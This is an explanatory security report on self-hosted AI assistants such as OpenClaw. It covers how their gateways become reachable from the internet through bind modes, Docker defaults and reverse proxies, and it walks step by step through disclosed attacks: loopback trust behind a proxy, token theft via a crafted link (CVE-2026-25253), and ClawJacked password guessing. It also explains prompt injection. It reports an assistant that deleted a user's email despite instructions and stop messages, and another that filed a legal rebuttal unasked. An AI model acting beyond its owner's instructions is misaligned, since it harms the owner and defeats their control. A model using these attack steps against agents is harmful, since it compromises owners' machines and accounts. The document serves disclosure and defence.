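# Internet-exposed gateways and broad default permissions in self-hosted AI assistants

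## What a self-hosted assistant is and what its gateway does

A self-hosted AI assistant is a program that a person installs on a machine they control, such as a spare computer at home or a rented server, to connect a large language model with their chat apps, files and online accounts. The owner messages it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it answers in the same chat. It can also run commands on the machine, edit files, browse the web and send messages to other people. Commercial assistants like ChatGPT Work or Microsoft Copilot pass files and prompts through servers that the user does not control, a complaint that opens TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*. Self-hosting keeps the program, its settings and its stored conversations with the owner, but the model usually runs at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which receives whatever text the program sends it.

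The best-known example is OpenClaw, free and open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. He renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and to OpenClaw on January 30, so scans of the internet search for all three names. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) extracted the dates from the project's version history in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*, and noted in mid-February that it had gathered 196,000 stars (a user's mark of interest on the code-hosting site GitHub) in under three months. The program runs continuously and starts work on a schedule as well as on request. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* includes stories of a developer whose assistant negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email overnight, and another whose assistant filed a legal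 rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked.

OpenClaw is one of many similar assistants. Willison uses "Claw", a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for the whole category of agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and both follow direct instructions and schedule tasks. Karpathy's list included nanobot, IronClaw, PicoClaw and NanoClaw. NanoClaw's core is only about 4,000 lines of code, and it runs everything in containers (isolated environments) by default. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*, a software directory entry, lists more than 30 messaging channels and built-in sandboxing for that variant. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a separate product with a similar general design. Researchers have measured OpenClaw far more than any of these, so most of the evidence concerns it, but all of them are always-on programs that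 have access to their owner's accounts and take instructions by chat.

### The gateway and what connects to it

OpenClaw is built around a single long-running program, the gateway. It holds the connections to the owner's messaging services, or channels. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* lists channels including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The owner's desktop app, command line, phone and scheduled automations also connect to the gateway. Details vary by version, and OpenClaw counted 106 releases in 230 days before the long pause that led to version 2.0 in August 2026.

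The gateway accepts network connections on a port (18789 by default), a number that identifies which program on a computer a connection is for. The bind address determines where connections can come from. OpenClaw's default is 127.0.0.1, the loopback address (or localhost), which a machine uses to connect to itself, so only programs on the same computer can reach the gateway. If the owner changes it to 0.0.0.0, the gateway accepts connections on every network interface the machine has. On a rented server with a public address, that normally means anyone on the internet can connect unless a firewall blocks the port.

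An owner can reach the assistant from elsewhere without exposing the gateway to the internet. OpenClaw recommends a virtual private network or Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into one private network. The alternative is an SSH tunnel, an encrypted login connection that carries the gateway's port to the owner's laptop. Some owners instead use a reverse proxy, a web server that receives outside requests and passes them to a program behind it. With a proxy in front, even a gateway that listens only on loopback can receive requests from strangers, which is one way panels have become public.

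The gateway also serves a web page on the same port. OpenClaw calls it the Control UI, and "control panel" is a plainer name for the same thing. The owner can chat with the assistant there, but the page is also an administrator's console. Its functions, as OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)* lists them, include:

- linking a messaging account by scanning a code
- installing skills and updating API keys, the credentials with which programs use online services
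- adding scheduled jobs
- editing the rules on which shell commands need approval
- rewriting the gateway's settings file and restarting the gateway with the new settings

Someone who gets into the panel can therefore lift the restrictions on the assistant before giving it an order.

Two checks normally control access to the panel. The first is the gateway token, a shared secret that a browser or app must present when it connects. According to OpenClaw, the setup wizard usually generates one even for a gateway bound to loopback. The second is device pairing, a one-time approval of each new browser or device, which the owner can grant from the command line. The gateway automatically approves direct connections from its own machine for convenience.

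What the assistant can do depends on its tools, the actions the model can call. When Willison asked an OpenClaw installation to list its tools on 1 February 2026, the list included reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web, fetching pages and controlling a browser. The shell tool can do the most, because a shell command can do nearly anything the user account running the gateway can do.

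Skills and paired devices add to what the assistant can do. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a particular job, often by combining existing tools. A paired device, which OpenClaw calls a node, is a phone or second computer that the owner has paired with the gateway, and it can give the gateway access to its camera, screen recording or location. The gateway keeps its settings and other stored state in ~/.openclaw, a directory in the owner's home folder. The main settings file there, openclaw.json, can contain the gateway token.

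### One request from start to finish

OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 describes an owner whose brother messages to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father. Instead of searching old email for the receipt, the owner tells the assistant to find the answer and send it to the brother.

When the owner sends a message on Telegram, the gateway receives it over its Telegram connection, and an adapter converts it into a standard form with the sender, the body and any attachments. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the next step, routing, in which the gateway assigns the message to a session (an ongoing conversation with its own history) and puts it in a queue. The queue keeps two messages in one session from being handled at the same time, which could corrupt the record or lead to conflicting actions.

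The next step is to assemble the context, meaning everything that the gateway sends to the model for this run. A language model keeps no record of its own between calls, so the gateway has to supply one every time. OpenClaw's *Context* divides the material into three parts:

- a system prompt, which the gateway rebuilds for each run from general rules, the list of permitted tools, the time, facts about the machine, and a set of files from the assistant's workspace, including one about the user
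- the conversation so far
- the results of earlier tool calls, along with any attachments

In a sample printout on the same page, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the tool definitions another 8,000. Skills appear in the prompt only as a name, a short description and a file location. If a skill looks relevant, the model has to open the file with its reading tool.

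Memory consists of notes on disk that the assistant can load later, while context is the text the model is currently processing, which is limited in size. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the gateway replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can omit important instructions. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user whose account Willison quotes, had told the assistant to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until told. The large inbox triggered compaction, the summary dropped the instruction, and the assistant began deleting mail. Messages telling it to stop had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

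Once the model has the context, it produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use. The gateway checks the values against the tool's definition, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. For the iPad question, the first call might search the owner's mailbox, the second might open the receipt and the third might send an iMessage to the brother. Shell commands run on the owner's machine, by default with no prompt for approval. The cycle ends when the model makes no more tool calls. The owner gets a confirmation on Telegram, and the gateway saves a transcript. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same sequence in more technical terms, with many rules for retries and interrupted runs.

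By the end of this errand, the model's context contains text that the owner did not write. Here it was a receipt from a shop, but an email can come from anyone. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model reads them while working and follows them as if the owner had given them. This works because the model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as parts of one body of text, with no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow.

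The gateway can start such a cycle without receiving a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a periodic turn, run every 30 minutes by default or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, in which the gateway instructs the model to read a checklist file and follow it. The sample checklist begins with a quick look for anything urgent in the inbox. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed phrase that the gateway discards. Heartbeats continue through the night unless the owner sets active hours, and by default the gateway does not forward their results to any chat, so an assistant with such a checklist can read new mail all day without anyone watching. Separate scheduled jobs run at times the owner chooses. Hermes Agent has both features; in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the recurring instruction runs as an ordinary turn whenever the conversation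 is idle.

All this requires a machine that stays on. Willison pointed out in February 2026 that scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent, ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open, which made OpenClaw's scheduling a selling point. Some owners bought a small computer for the purpose, often a Mac mini. Others rent a server. The documentation index on OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) page includes installation guides for Hetzner, DigitalOcean, Azure and several other hosts, as well as for the Raspberry Pi.

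### One trusted owner per gateway

OpenClaw's developers designed the system for one owner. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a gateway supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts.

Everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares its authority to use them. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including transcripts of other people's chats. A session's identifier only routes messages to the right conversation and does not verify who sent them. Anyone who can modify the files in ~/.openclaw counts as a trusted operator. Version 2.0 added shared sessions for teams, and an administrator can now give each teammate a named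 role with narrower powers. OpenClaw describes these roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", meaning that they help colleagues avoid accidents but will not stop a hostile one.

The same assumption determines which bug reports the developers accept. They close reports that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a login check, a policy or a sandbox, and reports that presuppose hostile users on one gateway. A reasonable argument for this is that the program is meant to run commands for its owner, so running them cannot in itself be a flaw, and no developer can promise that a language model will never be fooled. In the developers' experience, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise deciding first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and assuming that the model can be manipulated.

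The drawback is that security depends heavily on keeping strangers out. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine, is among the most serious failures of ordinary server software, and it usually requires a programming error. An OpenClaw gateway with default settings runs commands as a normal function, so a stranger whom it accepts as the owner can run them without exploiting any further flaw.

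## How a gateway becomes reachable from the internet

Strangers have to open a network connection to a gateway before they can try a password or token on it. OpenClaw's bind mode, set with gateway.bind, determines which of the machine's addresses accept connections. It does not control whether the machine has a public address or whether other programs pass outside traffic to the gateway. Owners have made gateways public in all of these ways, sometimes with the bind mode still at its most restrictive setting.

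### Bind modes

The October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists five modes:

| Mode | Where the gateway listens | Who can open a connection |
|---|---|---|
| loopback | 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same machine |
| lan | 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface | Anyone with a network route to the machine |
| tailnet | The machine's address in a Tailscale network | Devices in that private network, and programs on the same machine |
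| custom | An address the owner enters | Anyone with a route to that address |
| auto | 0.0.0.0 inside a container, 127.0.0.1 elsewhere | Depends on how the container connects to the outside |

The name "lan" stands for local area network. That describes the setting's effect on a desktop computer at home, where usually only devices on the same router can reach the gateway directly. On a rented server with a public address, the name is misleading because the same setting makes the gateway reachable from the whole internet.

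The custom mode can also expose the gateway more widely than the owner intended. If the machine does not have the address the owner entered, perhaps because of a typo or a network change, the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 instead of stopping. The tailnet mode falls back to loopback, which is safer, when the machine has no Tailscale address.

Tailscale also has two features, Serve and Funnel, that work with the gateway on loopback. Serve makes the gateway available to devices on the owner's private network, and Funnel to the public internet. When the owner turns on either one through OpenClaw, the gateway listens on loopback even in a container. A gateway behind Funnel can therefore be public even though its bind address is 127.0.0.1.

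In any mode wider than loopback, the gateway starts only if the owner has configured a token, a password or a login through a trusted proxy, so a stranger who connects to a gateway in lan mode normally still needs a credential. Clawdbot's *Gateway CLI* documented a version of this rule in January 2026.

### The dispute over the default

Many owners never change the defaults, so the default mode matters. On February 9, 2026, SecurityScorecard, a company that rates the security of other organizations, reported tens of thousands of exposed control panels and blamed them partly on unsafe defaults. According to the company, OpenClaw binds its control interface to all network interfaces by default (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Techzine gave the address as 0.0.0.0:18789 and reported the company's view that such a powerful tool should listen on 127.0.0.1.

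An ordinary installation already listened on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, by default. The January 15 version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), from when the project was still called Clawdbot, lists loopback as the default and advises owners to use the wider modes only with a login and "a real firewall". Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, which scans the internet and sells the resulting data, also wrote in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the program listens locally by default. The report uses data from January 31.

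The most direct evidence is the code. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an unsigned review, compared SecurityScorecard's claims with version 2026.2.6-3, from the days just before the company's report. In that version, the gateway uses loopback unless the command line or the settings file names another mode. The reviewer also found a likely source of the disagreement in the project's Docker Compose configuration file, which starts the gateway in lan mode. Docker is a widely used program for running software in containers, and Compose starts them from a file that lists their settings.

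The reviewer generally takes the project's side and finds no exploitable flaws among 59 claims by outside parties, which makes the concession about Docker more credible. The reviewer also cautions that 78% of the panels SecurityScorecard found still carried the Clawdbot or Moltbot name, and that such old versions may have been more permissive. Their default bind address is unlikely to have been more permissive, since the January 15 document, which uses the Clawdbot name, already gives loopback as the default.

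For containers, the default depended on how the owner started them, and the developers changed it several times in 2026:

- **Compose file.** The lan setting was there by early February. It was still there in March, in the file that accompanied OpenClaw's *feat(docker): add opt-in sandbox support for Docker deployments*. The project's Docker setup script also chooses lan, which OpenClaw explains as a way to let a browser on the host machine open the panel.
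- **Image started without Compose.** Before April, this gateway listened on loopback inside the container, where a published port could not reach it. The developers added a warning about the problem in a change titled *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, and told owners either to choose lan and set credentials or to let the container share the host's network.
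- **Podman, an alternative to Docker.** The launch script originally chose lan. OpenClaw later changed it to loopback and made lan an explicit choice.
- **Automatic detection.** From version 2026.4.7, which OpenClaw (2026) released on April 8, the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 when it detects that it is running in Docker or Podman and the owner has set no mode. A test release in May extended this to Fly Machines, which are virtual machines rented out by the hosting company Fly.io.

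The October 2026 text of OpenClaw's *Security* describes the exposed bind in container images as a deliberate exception to conservative defaults and tells owners to require a login when using it. In February 2026, SecurityScorecard's statement was therefore right about the project's Compose file but wrong about ordinary installations. Since April it has also been right about most containers in which the owner sets no mode.

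### Containers and published ports

The developers made the exception because the owner of a gateway in a container could not otherwise open its control panel, even from a browser on the same server. A container has its own network interfaces, including its own loopback, so 127.0.0.1 inside the container refers to the container, not the server. When the owner publishes a port, Docker passes connections from a port on the server to the container's ordinary network interface. A gateway that listens only on the container's loopback never receives them.

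The gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 inside its Docker container because on 127.0.0.1 even the owner couldn't reach the panel. By itself, this setting admits only other containers on the same network and machines with a route to the container's private address. Access from the internet comes from publishing the port. The Compose file publishes port 18789 without naming an address on the server, so Docker accepts connections on all of the server's addresses. Putting 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number would have limited connections to the server itself. SecurityScorecard's advice to listen on 127.0.0.1 is therefore sound for an ordinary installation, but in Docker the restriction has to go on the published port.

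A firewall on the server may not catch the mistake. Many owners of Linux servers use UFW, a simple tool for managing the system's firewall rules, to block everything except the port they log in through. UFW then lists 18789 as blocked, yet strangers can connect to a gateway that Docker has published there. A connection from outside takes this route:

1. A packet arrives at the server's public address, for port 18789.
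2. A rule that Docker has installed replaces the destination with the container's private address.
3. Because the destination is no longer the server itself, Linux treats the packet as traffic to forward and applies its forwarding rules.
4. Docker's own forwarding rules accept the packet. The UFW block is among the rules for traffic addressed to the server, and Linux never applies those to this packet.

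Docker applies the owner's rules in a separate list, DOCKER-USER, before its own. OpenClaw publishes a sample for this list that admits private addresses and the two standard web ports and drops other new connections. It also warns that such a rule can fail without an error message in two ways. IPv6 traffic has its own tables, so an IPv4 rule leaves IPv6 open. Network interface names differ between hosting companies' server images, and a rule with the wrong name blocks nothing. A firewall that the hosting company runs outside the server does not have this weakness, since it drops packets before Docker can redirect them.

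### One installation in three places

If an owner installs OpenClaw on a laptop at home and keeps the default settings, the gateway listens on loopback, so only programs on the laptop, including the owner's browser, can connect to it. The owner's phone cannot open the control panel, even on the same Wi-Fi. It can still send the assistant messages through Telegram from anywhere, because the gateway itself opens the connection to Telegram and receives messages over it.

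If the owner switches to lan mode, the phone and every other device on the home network, including visitors' devices, can open a connection to the panel. Devices on the internet still cannot, because a home router normally drops incoming connections that no device behind it has requested, unless the owner sets up port forwarding, which OpenClaw advises against. If the owner takes the laptop to a café or hotel while it is in lan mode, other people on the Wi-Fi there may be able to connect. On a Mac, the gateway by default also announces its presence and port number on the local network, so a nearby device can find it without searching.

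The owner then rents a cloud server and installs the same program there, again set to listen only on loopback. The server has a public address, but nothing answers at port 18789 on that address, so an internet scan doesn't find the gateway. Programs and other user accounts on the server can connect to it. The owner can also connect from home through an SSH tunnel, because the tunnel's connection to the gateway starts on the server itself.

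If the owner puts a reverse proxy such as nginx in front of the gateway, anyone on the internet can send requests through it, even though the bind mode is still loopback. The review of SecurityScorecard's claims gives the common advice to check the bind mode, but owners who do so will see the recommended value on a gateway that is open to the public.

In the third setup, the owner runs the gateway in a container on the same cloud server, using the project's Compose file unchanged. Unless the hosting company's firewall stops them, anyone on the internet can then connect to port 18789, even if UFW lists the port as blocked and the owner has changed no network settings. They still need the gateway token to use the panel.

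### How owners end up exposed

Outside containers, a gateway normally becomes public because of something its owner did after installation. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz of the security ratings company Bitsight reconstructs the usual steps from scans between January 27 and February 8, 2026, and from trying out the setup. Cruz presents this as what Bitsight believes happened. The explanation is plausible but not measured, because scans can count panels but cannot reveal why their owners made them public.

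According to Cruz, many owners want to use the assistant from anywhere and rent a server for it, for as little as about $5 a month. Online influencers recommended this, though some also warned viewers that there were "absolutely no guardrails". During setup, OpenClaw asks for a bind mode. Loopback does not allow access from elsewhere, and Tailscale requires the owner to set up and maintain a private network. The lan mode appears to give the owner access from anywhere with no further work.

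The owner then opens the server's address in a browser and gets an error message. Browsers provide some cryptographic functions only to pages loaded from the same machine or over HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP. In the versions Cruz examined, the control panel needed those functions to create the key that identifies a browser for device pairing. A newly rented server typically has neither a domain name nor the certificate that HTTPS requires, so the browser loads the panel over plain HTTP and the panel can't create the key.

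The error message recommended using HTTPS through Tailscale or opening the panel on the server itself. For owners who had to stay on HTTP, it also listed a setting, allowInsecureAuth, that would let them in with only a token. That setting was the least safe of the suggestions and the easiest to follow.

Cruz observed two common ways around the obstacle. Some owners put a reverse proxy on the server. Because the proxy connected from the same machine, the gateway treated a stranger's request as local. Cruz considered this the more dangerous choice because it could leave a panel open with no login, though the skill needed to set up a proxy may have put off beginners. Other owners turned on allowInsecureAuth, which takes a single change. According to the project's documentation at the time, this setting disabled device identity and pairing for the control panel, even over HTTPS, and was meant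 only for networks the owner trusted. Those owners still had to set a token or password.

Some owners may have reached the same result by following instructions. The quick start guide of E2B, a company that rents out isolated cloud environments, turns on allowInsecureAuth and a second setting that disables device checks, then starts the gateway in lan mode with a token. The environment in the sample code lasts one hour, which limits the exposure. A reader who copied the settings to a permanent server would not have had that limit.

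OpenClaw has since changed both parts of this path. By October 2026 the panel created its identity key with its own code instead of the browser's, so pairing works over plain HTTP. The setting that disabled device checks no longer has any effect. If the gateway uses a token or password and a proxy on the same machine forwards outside requests, the gateway rejects logins through the proxy until the owner lists the proxy as trusted. Owners who have not updated still have the old behavior.

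These changes strengthen the checks on visitors but do not make the gateway harder to reach. An owner who chooses lan mode on a rented server no longer gets the error. The panel opens over HTTP and works once the owner has approved the browser. Owners therefore no longer have that reason to weaken the device check, but the error might have led some of them to choose Tailscale instead. The connection is still unencrypted, so anyone who can read traffic between the browser and the server can copy the token.

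### Where the exposed gateways are

Scans from early 2026 are consistent with owners running gateways on rented servers. Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, looked up the networks of 2,500 addresses with exposed panels for *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (February 3, 2026). It found that 98.6% were on the networks of hosting or cloud companies, while only 20 addresses were on those of internet service providers and 16 were on business connections. Home routers probably explain much of this imbalance, since a gateway in lan mode behind one does not show up in an internet scan.

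The American hosting company DigitalOcean had the largest share of Hunt.io's sample, with 880 addresses (35.2%), followed by Alibaba Cloud with 660 (26.4%) and Tencent with 307 (12.3%). Censys found at least 30% of instances on Alibaba Cloud on January 31, but warned that this concentration probably reflected what its scanners could see. On February 9, SecurityScorecard found 45% on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean. Installations were clearly concentrated on rented servers, but the ranking of hosts is uncertain because the number of installations was growing quickly and each company identified panels in its own way.

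Most of these servers have addresses that belong to hosting companies, so the addresses reveal little about who runs the assistant. When Bitsight matched addresses to organizations, technology was the most common sector, which Cruz attributed to hosting companies being in that category. Bitsight also found instances on networks belonging to healthcare, finance, government and insurance organizations. Cruz considered these more worrying because they suggest that some assistants were running inside corporate networks.

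Hunt.io also recorded the port on which each of 17,470 panels answered:

| Port | Panels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18789, the gateway's default | 8,258 | 47.3% |
| 80, the standard port for HTTP | 5,263 | 30.1% |
| 443, the standard port for HTTPS | 3,299 | 18.9% |

The rest used other ports, such as 18888 and 8080. Hunt.io took the large number of panels on ports 80 and 443 as a sign that reverse proxies were widely used. This agrees with Cruz's account, although Docker can also publish a container directly on either port. Getting around the browser's restriction is a less likely reason for the panels on port 80, because a proxy there still delivers the page over plain HTTP. Their owners may also have turned on allowInsecureAuth, or left a page online that loaded but could not connect to the gateway. Bitsight's daily scans covered only port 18789, so they would have missed about half of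 the panels in Hunt.io's data.

Censys noted reports that many owners put their panels behind Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that relays visitors to a server without opening a port on it, but knew of no reliable figure for how many. A tunnel hides the server's address, but anyone who has the tunnel's web address can still try to connect unless the owner adds a login in front of it.

Hunt.io concluded that most exposed gateways were intentional server installations, not desktop programs exposed by accident, but the owners may not have meant to make them public. A gateway that answers on port 18789 of a cloud server may belong to someone who chose lan mode, or to someone who started the project's Compose file and relied on the UFW firewall. The port number is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine how much of the exposure came from the project's Docker defaults.

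## How a gateway decides whom to trust, and how that failed

A stranger who connects to a gateway must still pass its login checks, a token or password and then device pairing, before using the assistant. These checks are less strict for connections from the gateway's own machine. In January and February 2026, researchers found several weaknesses in this arrangement that could give an outsider the owner's powers.

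### Tokens, passwords and device pairing

An owner can choose among three ways of logging in. OpenClaw recommends the gateway token, a long random string, for most setups. A password works the same way, except that the owner usually makes it up. In trusted proxy mode, a separate web server in front of the gateway logs people in and passes their identity to the gateway in a header, a labeled line of text sent with a web request.

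Anyone who presents the gateway's token or password gets the owner's powers, because neither identifies a person. The gateway also has HTTP endpoints, addresses to which other programs can send requests. A program that includes the token or password in a request to these endpoints gets full operator powers, including the power to change settings and approve new devices, even if it requests fewer. For example, if an owner puts the token in a script that only needs to check whether a channel is working, that script can control the assistant.

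For device pairing, a browser creates a private key and matching public key when it first opens the control panel. It signs its connection requests with the private key, which it never sends over the network, and the gateway checks the signature with the public key. OpenClaw has one command to list waiting devices and another to approve one. A device stays paired until the owner removes it, even if the link that set it up has expired.

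Pairing limits the damage from a leaked token. Someone who copies the token from unencrypted traffic can't simply open the panel on another computer, because the gateway has never approved that computer. The token alone may still give access to the HTTP endpoints.

### Trust in connections from the same machine

The gateway automatically approves devices on its own machine, but a local program still has to present the token or password. The gateway also never locks out a local client for wrong guesses. According to OpenClaw, this second exemption ensures that the owner's own command line can always log in. Connections to the machine's Tailscale address count as remote, even when they come from that machine.

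These exemptions are reasonable on a machine that runs only the owner's programs. A program running under the owner's account can usually read the settings file, which may contain the token, and could approve its own device from the command line, so a pairing prompt would not stop it. The exemptions also fit OpenClaw's assumption that each gateway has one trusted operator.

The source address shows which machine made a connection, but not on whose behalf. A reverse proxy connects to the gateway for every visitor who sends it a request. A web browser runs code from every site the owner opens, and that code can also open connections. In both cases the connection comes from 127.0.0.1, even though a stranger caused the request.

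### Strangers behind a reverse proxy

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher at Dvuln, reported the proxy problem to the developers in January 2026. It affected gateways that listened only on loopback and had a reverse proxy such as nginx on the same server:

1. A stranger's browser connects to the proxy, which accepts visitors from the internet.
2. The proxy opens a second connection, from the server to the gateway at 127.0.0.1, and passes the stranger's request along.
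3. The gateway looks up the source address of the connection. The proxy made the connection, so the address is 127.0.0.1.
4. The gateway treats the stranger as a local client and approves the connection automatically.

Proxies can put the visitor's real address in a header, but the gateway can't accept every such header, because visitors can write one themselves. OpenClaw therefore lets the owner list the proxies whose headers it should accept, in a setting called trustedProxies. Unless the owner had filled in that list, the gateway treated every visitor as local. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) traced the error to the code that handles new connections.

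A second default made the problem worse. Until late January, a gateway with no token or password accepted every connection, a mode named "none" in the code. If an owner had set no secret because the gateway listened only on loopback, and then added a proxy, anyone on the internet could reach the assistant without logging in.

O'Reilly found more than 1,800 exposed control panels and examined some of them by hand. According to HackingPassion's blog post *Three Names in Four Days and 1,800 Servers Leaking Credentials*, eight of the examined panels were completely open, so that anyone could run commands and view the configuration, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between. The post doesn't give the size of that middle group, so the proportion of examined panels that were open can't be calculated, and the eight should not be read as eight out of 1,800. The post also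 gets some details of the software wrong, including the port, so its numbers are best treated as approximate.

Since the developers fixed the error on January 26, a request with proxy headers no longer counts as local if it comes from a proxy that isn't on the owner's list. Under the later rule against logins through an unlisted proxy, an HTTP request gets an error stating that the gateway can't attribute it, and the panel's connection fails with advice to configure the list. OpenClaw also tells owners to make the proxy overwrite any address header a visitor sends, because a proxy that only adds to the header would pass on any false address in it.

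This defense depends on the headers. If a proxy adds none, the gateway has no evidence that a stranger is behind the connection, and nginx adds them only if configured to. A visitor coming through such a proxy would still need the token or password, but the gateway might approve the visitor's device as local.

A related flaw appeared in the trusted proxy mode. When the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, the owner has to list 127.0.0.1 as a trusted address, but every other program on the machine connects from that address too. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026), an advisory dated July 2, a local program could forge the identity header that normally only the proxy sends. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* describes what appears to be the same flaw in versions before 2026.5.18 and adds that the attacker could log in as any operator. This flaw is much less serious than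 the one O'Reilly found because the attacker needed access to a program on the machine. The current version of the gateway rejects proxies on the same machine in this mode unless the owner explicitly allows them.

### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

The next failure, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, affected gateways that had no proxy in front of them and no public address. The security company depthfirst discovered it and published an account on February 1, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026).

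The control panel is a web page that can connect to a gateway at any address, and a link to the panel could include the address to use. The first part of the attack took advantage of that:

1. The owner has used the control panel before, so the browser has stored the gateway token.
2. The owner clicks an attacker's link or visits a page that opens it. The link leads to the owner's own panel but names a server run by the attacker as the gateway.
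3. The panel saves the new address and connects to it immediately, without asking the owner.
4. The panel sends the stored token as part of the normal login, and the attacker's server records it.

If the gateway was public, the attacker could now log in to it. Most owners ran it on loopback, where outside machines cannot connect even with a stolen token, so depthfirst needed a second flaw to get around that. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, a rule called the same-origin policy. They do not apply it to WebSockets, the long-lived two-way connections that the control panel uses to communicate with the gateway. The browser only reports which site started the connection and leaves the receiving program to decide whether to accept it, but OpenClaw's gateway did not check.

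The attacker's page, still open in the owner's browser, could therefore connect to the gateway on the owner's machine and log in with the stolen token. Since the token carried administrator powers, the attacker could turn off the prompts for dangerous commands, move command execution out of the sandbox and run any command on the computer. According to depthfirst, this took milliseconds and required no typing or approval from the owner.

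The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), confirms that gateways listening only on loopback were vulnerable and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected any installation whose owner had logged in to the control panel. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it by making the panel ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway address. Updating does not cancel a leaked token, so depthfirst advised owners who suspected a leak to replace theirs.

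Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes CVE-2026-25253 differently, as an endpoint on the gateway that let anyone download the owner's stored API keys without logging in. In the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the software takes a gateway address from a link, connects to it automatically and sends a token. The project's advisory and depthfirst describe the same flaw as NVD, and neither mentions an open endpoint. Their account should be preferred because it comes from the people who found the flaw and the people who fixed it. Hunt.io also treats Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw as three related projects, although they are successive names for one program, which suggests that Hunt.io did not know the software well.

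Hunt.io claimed that more than 17,500 instances were vulnerable to this CVE, but it counted them by matching web page titles. That method shows how many control panels were visible, not which of them ran an unpatched version. An attacker also didn't need a visible panel, because a laptop behind a home router was vulnerable too if its owner clicked the link.

### ClawJacked: a website that guessed the password

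Later in February, researchers at Oasis Security found another way for a website to take over a local gateway, this time without a stolen token. The company named the attack ClawJacked. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) explains how three weaknesses combined to make it possible.

By then the gateway checked which website had started a connection, but only for clients that identified themselves as the control panel or the chat widget. It skipped the check for the command line and the phone apps because the developers had assumed that these do not run in a browser. A script on a web page could therefore avoid the check by claiming to be the command line.

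The second weakness was that the limit on password guesses did not apply to loopback addresses. The gateway locked other clients out for five minutes after ten attempts in 60 seconds, but it did not even record failed attempts from loopback addresses. The script ran in the owner's browser, on the owner's machine, so its connections came from 127.0.0.1 and it could guess without limit. In a laboratory test, Luz made more than 300 attempts per second from a browser.

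After guessing the password, the script still had to register as a new device. The gateway approved the registration automatically, again because the connection was local, without prompting the owner. The script then had a session with administrator powers.

Whether a public website could open such a connection depended on the browser. In October 2025, Chrome and Edge began asking for permission when a public page contacted the local network, but the prompt did not yet cover WebSockets. Firefox's prompt did cover them, but it was on by default only for users of its strictest tracking protection. Safari blocked the connection if the website used HTTPS, as most do. In early 2026, the attack therefore worked without a permission prompt in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox.

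The attack only worked if the attacker could guess the secret, so Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) is too broad in describing it as a way for any website to take full control of an assistant. GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) calls the flaw serious but conditional, since the owner has to open a malicious page and the attacker has to guess the password. Guessing was not a practical risk for owners who kept the random token from the setup wizard, but it was for those who had replaced it with a familiar word. The developers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report.

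Some coverage confuses the two browser attacks. Rootshell's *OpenClaw’s Local Agent Flaw (CVE-2026-25253) Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Your AI Assistant* (2026) describes ClawJacked under the earlier flaw's number. ClawJacked has its own entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, with a severity score of 7.5. The attacks are easy to confuse because both start with a web page in the owner's browser and end with control of a gateway that outsiders can't reach. But the earlier attack stole the token, so even a perfectly random one gave no protection. An owner who had installed version 2026.1.29 to fix the first flaw still needed version 2026.2.25 to fix the second.

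### How long a secret resists guessing

The strength of a secret depends on how many values an attacker has to try and how fast they can try them. A standard US keyboard produces 94 visible characters, so an attacker can guess a one-character token in at most 94 tries. OpenClaw suggests generating a token from 32 random bytes. Each byte has 256 (2^8) possible values, so 32 bytes have 2^256, about 1.2 × 10^77.

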